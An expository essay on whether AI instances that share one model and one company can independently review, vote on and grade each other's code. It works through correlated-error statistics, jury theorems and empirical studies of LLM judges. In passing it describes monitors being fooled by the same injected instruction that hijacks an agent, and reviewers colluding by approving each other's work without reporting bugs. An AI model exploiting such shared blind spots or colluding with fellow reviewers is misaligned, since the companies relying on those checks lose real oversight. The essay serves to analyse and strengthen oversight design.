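# Independence of oversight when AI instances share one origin and one principal

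## What independence means when the reviewers are copies

A check is worth little if the checker makes the same mistakes as whoever did the work. Auditors and software engineers call a checker without this problem independent, and their rules for ensuring independence assume that checkers are people. AI developers now use AI systems to write software and to review, test and grade it. Often the systems doing the work and those checking it are copies of one model, trained and instructed by one company. The value of such a check depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes, whether they would cooperate with each other, and who controls them.

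Suppose a company asks an AI model to change the code that logs customers out after a period of inactivity. One copy of the model writes the change, and a second copy reviews it and reports no defects. The company requires three more approvals before the change goes live, so three more copies review it, and each votes yes. The change has now passed four reviews, but they may not amount to four independent opinions, because copies of the same model did them all.

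When one copy of a model writes a code change and four others review it or vote on it, the number of independent opinions behind an approval depends on the kind of error, if there is one. If the author mistypes a variable name, a slip it would probably not repeat if it wrote the change again, each of the other copies reads the code afresh and has a fair chance of noticing. Their approval then represents close to four separate opinions. But if the model picked up in training the false belief that a certain library function returns universal time, when it returns local time, every copy shares that belief. The author writes the bug, the other four approve it, and the company has in effect received only one opinion. If the request itself is wrong, for example because it sets a limit of thirty minutes where the contract with customers says ten, even a reviewer from a rival developer would approve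 the code when checking it against the request.

Engineers call the last two cases common-mode failures, in which several checks fail at once for one shared reason. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, calculate that if the misses of any two copies correlate at 0.5, the effective number of votes never exceeds two, however many copies vote.

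### Instances, principals and checks

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context, the text it has received and produced so far. Instances of one model are literal copies. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had grown worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes it, replied in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's website that Anthropic loads one unchanging file onto tens of thousands of identical servers. Such a file holds the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input.

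A model's lineage includes its weights, base model, training data and training procedure. If a company fine-tunes (trains further for a specific purpose) two models from the same base, their weights differ but their lineage is largely the same. Instances share an origin when their lineage is wholly or largely the same.

The principal is the party that trains, deploys, instructs or pays for an AI system or a reviewer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and conduct it intends for its models, uses the word more narrowly, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. One Claude instance can also be another's principal. An instance that directs others acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information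 rather than instructions. Two instances can also serve opposite sides, as when each negotiates for a different person. So instances that share an origin don't necessarily share a principal, although in the login case the company is both.

A review is an examination of one piece of work by an instance or person other than its author, and it produces findings. An audit examines a whole system or organisation against a stated standard, usually for the benefit of somebody outside it. A vote is a verdict given without findings and combined with other verdicts under some rule. Shared origin affects some of these outputs more than others. If a copy reports a bug, an engineer can reproduce it regardless of who found it. If a copy reports that it found nothing, the report is only as reliable as the copy's chance of noticing a bug if there were one. Correlation between copies therefore weakens approvals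 but not findings, and a vote to approve contains no findings to check.

### Three ways to be independent

Reviewers are statistically independent when one reviewer's error does not make another's more likely. They are strategically independent when they do not coordinate with each other or with those they review. They are institutionally independent when their appointment, pay and instructions do not depend on the party under review. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, provided that "error" means a fault the reviewer did not see.

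Reviewers who have no contact with each other can still fail to be statistically independent. IEEE Standard 1012, which covers software checking, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. They then miss the same bugs, even though they have never communicated and nobody has bribed or instructed them. Human programmers have the same problem. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Ghanem takes as a precedent, studied 27 programs that programmers had written independently to one specification, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

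Review can fail for purely strategic reasons. Suppose two reviewers come from different developers, work for different clients and have quite different blind spots, but each needs the other's approval for its own work. They come to approve each other's changes without reporting the bugs they see. This is collusion, meaning coordination that defeats the purpose of a check, whether the parties agree to it in messages or fall into it without communicating.

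A review can lack institutional independence even when the reviewer is competent and honest. For example, a company might use a reviewing model from another developer but leave security out of its instructions, and so receive a clean report on everything else. Or the company might run the review five times and file the report it likes best.

In the login case, one company instructs all five copies, so they have no institutional independence. They are not statistically independent on the library bug, but they largely are on the typing slip. We can't tell from the case whether the copies would coordinate. A remedy for one failure may not help with another. For example, a reviewer from a different developer may notice the library bug, but the same company still writes its instructions.

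Statistical independence is also a property of a pair, not of a single reviewer. Ghanem defines it this way because the same reviewer may be independent of one author and correlated with another. A reviewer can also lose independence during the work. For example, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view of the code is no longer a separate check on that verdict.

### What instances can share

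Ghanem and Al-Bander use the word "substrate" for the technical components that a system depends on "and whose failures it inherits". They list the model family and version, the fine-tuning and alignment data, the tools, the guardrails and the hosting. Ghanem's own list adds the method of checking and the standard the work is checked against, neither of which is a component.

Identical weights are the strongest link between the copies. They give every copy the same false belief about the library function and the same weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a malicious instruction that hijacks an agent, for example from inside a file it reads, also tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family. The review then fails when the company needs it to catch a hijacked agent.

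Models from rival developers have different weights, but they train on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models differed only marginally and made broadly the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Cross-vendor review, in which the reviewer comes from a different developer than the author's, therefore changes the training procedure and some of the lineage, but much of the training data stays the same.

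Instructions and tools are easier to overlook because they sit outside the model. If one standing prompt tells every reviewer to skip configuration files, nobody reads them, whichever company trained the reviewers. The mistaken thirty-minute limit is another example. Ghanem observes that an error in the specification passes every check that only compares the work with the specification.

Reviewers may also miss the same problem because they share evidence. All the reviewers of a code change may read the same log or the same summary by its author, and if the summary leaves something out, they all lack it. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) tried to isolate this effect in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*. They gave eight AI services damaged records to repair, either with the same damage for all eight or with damage drawn separately for each. The average failure rate was nearly the same,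 at 59.23% with separate damage and 59.91% with shared damage, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose by about half, from 4.59% to 6.98%. The paper has not been peer reviewed and the study missed its own criteria for a confirmed result, so it is better used as an illustration of the effect than as an estimate of its size. It does show why you cannot tell from an average score whether a panel fails together.

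Finally, instances can share a principal, who may have trained them, written their instructions, and kept the right to decide which of their reports count.

A deterministic check, such as a test, proof checker or rule engine, gives the same verdict each time and contains no learned model, so it shares much less with the instance it checks than a copy does. Ghanem argues that such tools restore independence for the classes of fault they cover. But if an instance mistakenly treats the library's output as universal time and also writes the tests, the tests will expect universal time and miss the error.

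### Why copies still differ

Copies of one model disagree partly by chance, and a company might mistake this for disagreement among independent reviewers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this sampling is why the same question brings different answers. In practice, answers still vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token.

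This sort of randomness helps reviewers catch occasional slips, but does little to correct a mistaken belief they share. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer about the library function in 95% of draws. Four reviewers drawing separately will all repeat the mistake about four times in five. Their draws are statistically independent, but the panel is nearly useless on that question because every reviewer is likely to make the same mistake.

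Differences in context and role are more useful. The author may have spent hours on failed attempts and stopped questioning an early assumption, while a reviewer sees only the finished change. The reviewer's task is also to find faults, whereas the author's was to produce a working program. These differences can bring up knowledge that the model had but the author did not apply, though they cannot supply knowledge that the weights lack. A company can lose the benefit by giving the reviewer the author's explanation of why the change is correct.

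### How much work copies already check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the fullest figures, which are self-reported. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Engineers still direct and review the work, but the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Boris Cherny of Anthropic goes further in an interview with Fortune (2026), describing his employer's programming tool, Claude Code, as fully writing, reviewing and security-scanning itself.

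Anthropic also estimates that the automated reviewer, run over past changes, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic credits that code to its engineers and presents the result as Claude finding what they missed, so the estimate covers Claude reviewing human-written code. The most important case now is Claude reviewing code written by Claude, where the reviewer could do worse because it may share the beliefs that produced the bug.

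Copies of Claude also grade Claude's work. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, as graded by a Claude judge. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a human researcher had gone off course, asked Claude models for a better next step, and had a separate Claude compare each suggestion with what the human did. The judge chose the best model's step in 64% of cases. To check for bias, Anthropic added 127 moments at which the human had chosen well. There the judge chose the model's step only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour the model. The judge also had access to each session's outcome, which the competing models did not, and this is the kind of difference in context that makes a copy useful as a checker. The bias check cannot detect a mistaken idea about good research shared by the judge and the models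 it grades.

### What Anthropic's constitution tells the copies

Anthropic discusses the fact that Claude runs as many copies in several passages of the constitution. In one, it asks Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, and to think of its decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices". In another, it advises restraint when an instance finds evidence of fraud during a task and is considering whether to act on its own, partly because errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may then be harder to correct. This acknowledges that copies can repeat each other's mistakes, but the passage is meant to make a single instance cautious about drastic action and does not address copies that check one another.

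Anthropic tells Claude that in grey areas it need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and operators can have independent safeguards. This advice is sensible for an assistant with other safeguards behind it, but it could work badly on a panel of copies. If the other safeguards are more instances of Claude, each may let a doubtful case through because it expects another to stop it.

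The constitution also asks Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally needed. Soldiers and officials could block such a seizure by refusing to take part. They were a useful check partly because they decided separately, so a plotter could never count on all of them. Copies that receive the same order are likely to decide much more alike. If training has given Claude the disposition that Anthropic wants, nearly all of them will refuse and be a firmer obstacle than most armies would have been, but nearly all will comply if training failed on this point.

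## How correlation reduces the value of extra votes and reviews

The usual argument for asking several reviewers rather than one goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is right. Members vote independently, and each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. As Kaniovski explains in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), an odd-numbered group is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For example, nine independent voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a right majority about 98% of the time.

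Adding two voters to an odd-numbered panel changes the verdict only if the panel has split by a single vote and both newcomers back the losing answer. The new votes then either correct a wrong verdict or overturn a right one. If p is each voter's chance of being right, a correction is p/(1−p) times as likely as an error, so when p is 0.8 an extra pair helps four times as often as it hurts. When p is 0.2 the odds reverse, and every extra pair makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

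Condorcet's theorem requires votes to be independent once the right answer is fixed. Competent voters can still agree often, because they are often right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, offer a way to test this condition. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and hear that the first ten jurors all voted to acquit. Under Condorcet's condition, the ten votes should not change your prediction of the eleventh. Most people would suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too, in which case the votes are not independent.

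### A panel of nine copies

Suppose nine copies of one model judge whether code changes are correct. On 80% of the changes, each copy is right with probability 0.95. On the other 20%, which involve something the model has got wrong, such as the library function's time zone, that probability falls to 0.2. A single copy is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. A company that measures this score and applies Condorcet's theorem will expect a majority of nine to be right with probability of about 0.980.

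The majority of nine actually scores about 0.804. It is almost never wrong on the easy changes, which contribute 0.800. On the hard changes, five or more of the nine copies are right only about 2% of the time, which adds 0.004. Three copies would score slightly higher, at 0.815, because they already remove most of the errors on easy changes, and further copies mainly remove the occasional correct majority on hard ones. As the panel grows without limit, its score falls toward 0.80, the score of a single copy.

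The copies in this example answer without influencing each other, and if we already know whether a change is easy or hard, one copy's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Across all changes, though, their errors are correlated. Each copy is wrong on 20% of changes overall, but if one copy is wrong, the change is probably a hard one, and the chance that a second copy is also wrong rises to 65%.

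Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence, which Condorcet's theorem requires at the same time, are in fundamental tension. The nine copies show one way this tension can arise. Their votes are independent on any single hard change, but each copy does worse than a coin toss. The copies are competent when averaged over all changes, but then their votes are no longer independent.

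Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a certain bound, though Kaniovski notes that the bound tightens as the group grows. A large crowd of people may still stay below it, because most pairs have little in common and the average correlation can fall as more people join. But a tenth copy of a model is as correlated with the other nine as they are with each other, so adding it tightens the bound without lowering the average correlation.

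Ladha also studied interchangeable voters, such as copies. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes his method as treating the votes as independent once some hidden factor is fixed. In our example, that factor is whether the change is easy or hard. Ladha found that a majority can still beat a single voter under broad conditions, but that its advantage declines as correlation rises, and strong correlation can keep its accuracy from ever approaching certainty. With enough votes from copies, the majority gives whichever answer the model gives most often on each item, so its accuracy settles at the share of items on which one copy is right more often than not.

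### When two reviewers miss the same bug

Reviewing for bugs differs from voting because one reviewer who finds the bug may be enough. If each of the hard changes above contains a bug that a copy notices with probability 0.2, a majority of nine copies will report it about 2% of the time, but at least one will report it 87% of the time. A company that blocks a change on any single report therefore gets far more from extra copies than one that counts votes. It also gets more false alarms. If each copy wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, at least one of nine will object to 37% of them. Somebody has to separate the real reports from the false ones, and another copy would tend to dismiss the real ones unless they include something it can verify, such as an input that makes the program fail.

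A bug escapes altogether only if every reviewer misses it. For two reviewers we can calculate the chance of this from their miss rate and the correlation between their misses. Write 1 when a reviewer misses the bug and 0 when the reviewer catches it. If both have miss rate p, the covariance of these two numbers is the chance that both miss, minus p². Each number has variance p(1−p), and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by that variance. Rearranging gives:

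Pr(both miss) = p² + ρp(1−p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bugs and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of bugs get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and to 10% if ρ is 1. The second reviewer therefore catches 90% of the bugs the first one misses when ρ is 0, 45% when ρ is 0.5, and none when ρ is 1.

### The effective number of votes

With more than two reviewers, a common summary of correlation's effect is the effective number of votes, a measure statisticians borrowed from survey sampling. A pollster learns less from interviewing ten people in one household than from interviewing ten strangers, and the effective number measures how much less.

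Take n votes, each with variance p(1−p), and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is p(1−p)/n × [1 + (n−1)ρ]. The average of m independent votes has variance p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent votes that the n correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is therefore two. Nine votes are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. In the example of easy and hard changes, two copies are both wrong 13% of the time, against 4% if they were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The nine copies are worth 1.6 votes, and no number of copies would be worth more than 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine real models from seven families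 and found them worth little more than two votes.

The formula measures how much an average varies, not how often the majority is right. A panel worth 1.8 votes could be excellent if its members are rarely wrong. The formula also assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is reasonable for identical copies but less so for a panel that mixes three copies of one model with two of another.

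### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The correlation need not come from shared weights. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee asked why programs that separate teams write to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Their answer was that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem adapts their model to an author and a reviewer. For each task x, let b(x) be the probability that the author introduces a flaw, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses the flaw if it is there. Author and reviewer work separately, so on a given task a flaw gets into the code and past the reviewer with probability b(x) × t(x). Averaged over all tasks:

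escape rate = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

A company that multiplies the two average error rates leaves out the covariance. If both error rates rise, or at least never fall, as tasks get harder, the covariance cannot be negative. It is zero only in special cases, such as when the reviewer finds every task equally difficult.

Suppose, using the same numbers as for the panel of nine, that the author introduces a flaw with probability 0.05 on easy tasks and 0.8 on hard ones, and that the reviewer, a copy of the author, misses it with the same probabilities. Both probabilities average 0.2 across tasks, so multiplying the averages predicts that 4% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. The true figure is 13%, and the covariance between the two probabilities accounts for the 9-point difference.

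This happens to human programmers too, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. Using copies of one model adds a second cause, because a model tends not to flag code it would have written itself. There are signs that AI reviewers also find the same items difficult. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged harmless items separately, and a majority raised a false alarm 13 percentage points more often than independence would predict, which the paper attributes to items that were hard for all of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that ten AI systems looking for errors planted in astrophysics papers agreed more on which papers were difficult than on which particular errors they caught.

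Ghanem proposes a ratio that a company could measure. It would divide the reviewer's miss rate on flaws the author introduced by the reviewer's miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the author's, the ratio is 1. In the example, the reviewer misses 65% of the flaws introduced by another copy of itself but only 20% of the others, so the ratio is 3.25. To measure this, the company needs a set of tasks with flaws whose locations it already knows.

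The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if a developer forces two teams to use different methods, the pair can in principle do better than an independent pair when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose we replace the reviewing copy with a reviewer who misses 25% of flaws on easy tasks and none on hard ones. Its average miss rate is still 20%, but only 1% of tasks now end with an undetected flaw, compared with 13% for the copy and 4% under independence. No real reviewer complements an author this well, but a test that runs the program in two time zones comes close for the library bug. Ladha found that negative dependence between groups of voters can similarly raise the majority's accuracy, even if some voters are poorly informed.

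### The common-shock model

Engineers who design redundant safety systems, such as backup pumps, use a simpler model of shared failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to AI reviewers. With probability γ, a bug is one that every copy misses for the same reason. Otherwise each copy misses it independently with probability q. The miss rate of one copy is then p = γ + (1−γ)q, and the chance that a bug escapes k copies is:

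escape rate = γ + (1−γ)q^k

Adding copies shrinks q^k towards zero but does not change γ, so the escape rate never falls below γ. If each copy misses 10% of bugs and the correlation is 0.5, the model gives a γ of about 5.3% and a q of 5%. One copy lets 10% of bugs through and two let through 5.5%, which matches the earlier formula. Three let through 5.28% and a thousand let through 5.26%, so copies beyond the third add almost no benefit.

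The beta factor, γ/p, is the share of a reviewer's misses that have the common cause, and here it is 0.53. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the beta factors expected under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, are roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design.

The model also shows when one unrelated reviewer is worth more than any number of copies. Suppose one copy has reviewed a change, and the company can add either more copies or one reviewer who shares nothing with them and misses a fraction r of bugs. The unrelated reviewer brings the escape rate to p × r, while more copies can never bring it below γ. The unrelated reviewer is therefore better whenever p × r is less than γ, which is the same as r being less than the beta factor, γ/p. In the example, even a reviewer who misses half of all bugs is better, because the escape rate falls to 5% (50% of 10%),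 compared with 5.26% for a thousand copies.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the unrelated reviewer, which will find some of the same bugs hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that multiplying the two miss rates gives an ideal that a company can't simply buy. But a reviewer that falls short of this ideal can still help. If it misses 10% of bugs and its misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the copy's, 2.8% of bugs escape both, about half of what the thousand copies let through. The advantage disappears only when the correlation reaches about 0.47, nearly as high as the correlation between the copies themselves.

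### What the correlation between pairs leaves open

The claim that one unrelated reviewer beats any number of copies depends on γ, which we can't work out from the correlation between pairs. Taiko Toeda pointed this out after replicating Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations. Ghanem and Al-Bander now give an example that compares two explanations for a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44. In the common-shock model, there are some bugs that every copy misses. In the other model, bugs vary smoothly in difficulty, and each copy has some chance of catching even the hardest. The table shows the share of bugs that escape every reviewer.

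| Reviewers | Common shock | Smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two explanations predict the same miss rates for one reviewer and for two, so no amount of data on pairs can distinguish them. With nine reviewers, their predictions differ by a factor of five. If difficulty varies smoothly, the miss rate has no floor, and nine copies let through slightly less than the 1% that one copy and one ideal unrelated reviewer would. The common-shock model gives the highest floor that fits the data on pairs, about 4.6% here. To find the actual floor, a company has to test panels of three or more reviewers on known bugs, and three may be too few to distinguish a small floor from none.

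Copies of a model probably come close to having a floor, but don't quite have one, because a model samples its answers and so is rarely certain to repeat a false belief. But if each copy overlooks the library bug 95% of the time, a company would need 45 copies to reduce the chance that they all overlook it to 10%. For a panel of any practical size, this bug behaves much as it would in the common-shock model.

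Majority votes have the same problem. Kaniovski considers three jurors who are each right with probability 0.75 and whose votes have a correlation of 0.2. If they were independent, their majority would be right 84% of the time. With the correlation, the figure can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, so the panel may be worse than one juror or better than three independent ones. The result depends on how often two jurors are wrong together and how often all three are, because two errors are enough to make the majority wrong and a third does no further harm. In the worst case, exactly two jurors are wrong 30% of the time and all three never are. In the best case, all three are wrong 10% of the time and exactly two never are.

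*More, better or different?* (2024) gives a more extreme case, in which a bare majority of the jurors is right every time, but the jurors who form that majority change at random. In a large group, each juror is then right barely more than half the time, yet the majority vote is always right. A bound that uses only the correlations between pairs of jurors would guarantee almost nothing about the accuracy of such a group's vote.

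The cause of the dependence also matters in practice. *VStress* (2026) simulated verifiers that all had an error rate of 35% and varied only how their errors depended on each other. It compared a majority vote of five runs with a single run on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on valid and invalid items. The majority vote raised balanced accuracy by 11 percentage points when the runs were independent and by 5 when they shared a cause of error in their prompt. When an adversary had aligned the runs' errors, the vote lowered it by about 1 point. These figures come from synthetic data, so we can't infer from them which pattern real verifiers follow.

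### Jurors who see the same evidence

Dietrich and List show that shared evidence also limits a panel, even if its members reason well. In Condorcet's model, each juror's vote depends directly on whether the defendant is guilty, as if every juror had a private view of the crime. Real jurors all see the same body of evidence, and the facts affect their votes only through that evidence, which is sometimes misleading. In Dietrich and List's example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and the jurors believe it could only have got there if that person had been present.

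Dietrich and List define a juror's competence as the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, one who makes the best possible use of it but doesn't know the truth. They assume that each juror's competence is above one half and that jurors' readings are independent given the evidence. The majority of a large jury will then almost certainly read the evidence as the ideal observer would. But as the jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

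For example, suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. One juror reaches the right verdict 74% of the time, including the 2% of cases in which the juror misreads misleading evidence. Nine jurors reach it 88% of the time, and no jury, however large, gets above 90%. Adding jurors makes the majority less likely to misread the evidence, but it can't correct misleading evidence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury would leave a one-in-ten chance of error. Dietrich and List conclude that a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much doubt counts as reasonable.

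They contrast this with earlier work such as Ladha's, in which correlation usually means that a group needs more members to approach certainty, as long as the correlation isn't too high. In their own model, the group's accuracy levels off below certainty as the group grows.

The result applies to reviewers with different origins as much as to copies. If every reviewer of the login change reads only the author's summary, a panel of models from five developers is no more able to notice what the summary omits than a panel from one. A more capable model doesn't help either, since the ceiling holds even for an ideal reader. The company has to give at least one reviewer other evidence, such as by having it read the customer's contract or run the program and time how long an idle session stays open.

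## How correlated the errors of real models are

We can only learn how often real models err together by measuring it. Most researchers have compared different models, because public leaderboards already hold many models' answers to the same questions. Others have sampled many answers from one model, which shows directly how copies behave. The correlation between different models' errors sets a lower limit on the correlation between copies' errors.

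### Programs written to one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this condition in 1986. Students at two universities, working without contact, wrote the 27 Pascal programs, each of which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs, which produced the joint failures described earlier. The researchers later traced most of these failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

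*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The 23 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

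One geometric mistake caused most of these joint failures. The specification required programs to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs checked the circle through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several developers' models, although no program written with OpenAI's tool failed on any input.

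Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. So voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, even though the programs did not fail independently.

The reported counts show how both can be true. They fit a pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 or so inputs, while one very poor program fails on 10,469 inputs that the others get right. Averaged over all 48 programs, the poor program accounts for 218 of the 387 failures per program and the shared mistake for about 157. In a group of three, the other two members always outvote the poor program, so its failures disappear. The shared mistake survives when at least two members have it. This happens in 31% of groups, only slightly below the 37.5% of single programs that have the mistake, so this part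 of the average falls only from 157 to 131.

Larger groups would reduce the shared failures further, because fewer than half of the programs have the mistake. If more than half had it, as could happen if copies of one model wrote them all, larger groups would fail more often. We can't estimate how likely that is from this experiment, because each combination produced only one program. The experiment also covers only one specification, which is ambiguous in places.

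### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues made a much larger comparison. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, the figure mentioned earlier. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

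In the Hugging Face data, with other features held constant, pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

A company can't always tell from the developer's name whether two models are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

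Agreement on wrong answers matters most when several wrong answers are possible, because errors concentrated on one answer can win a vote that scattered errors would lose. It matters less when reviewers can only approve or reject, since two reviewers who are both wrong about an item always agree. The relevant measure is then how often both are wrong about the same item.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that reflects both kinds of overlap. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

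CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

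Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, they exceed chance by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a CAPA of about 0.42. The raw 80% overstates their similarity because most of that agreement is expected by chance at their level of accuracy.

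Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models in five bands of accuracy, comparing each model only with models from other developers in its own band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, and its cause remains unknown.

### Judges give similar models higher scores

These shared errors distort the scores that models give each other. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer as a judge and graded the other models against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge made the same mistake. The effect was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. Models better than the judge scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers that the judge got wrong.

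Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, using only the judges' own knowledge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the two in the wrong order.

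All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Excluding a model from judging its own work therefore doesn't remove the bias if the replacement judge makes similar mistakes. But the experiment shows only a correlation. Goel and colleagues note that to establish a cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

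### Panels of different models

Kohli tested how much such similarity weakens a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. Even when all nine models gave the same label, as they did on 319 items, about 29 of those labels were wrong.

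On the main set of sentences, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, its best member 71.8%, and its average member only about 67.5%. On two other sets, the panel trailed its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a company can only know which judge is best if it has tested them on labelled examples. If it hasn't, the panel is still useful because it scored higher than its average member on the main set.

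Using models from different families lowered the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, except that asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set, while the nine models are worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison is rough. The ten labels are drawn at random from all the annotators' pooled answers, so they don't reflect any habits that make particular people err together. The annotators also helped set the majority label that counts as correct. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, although the nine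 models were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

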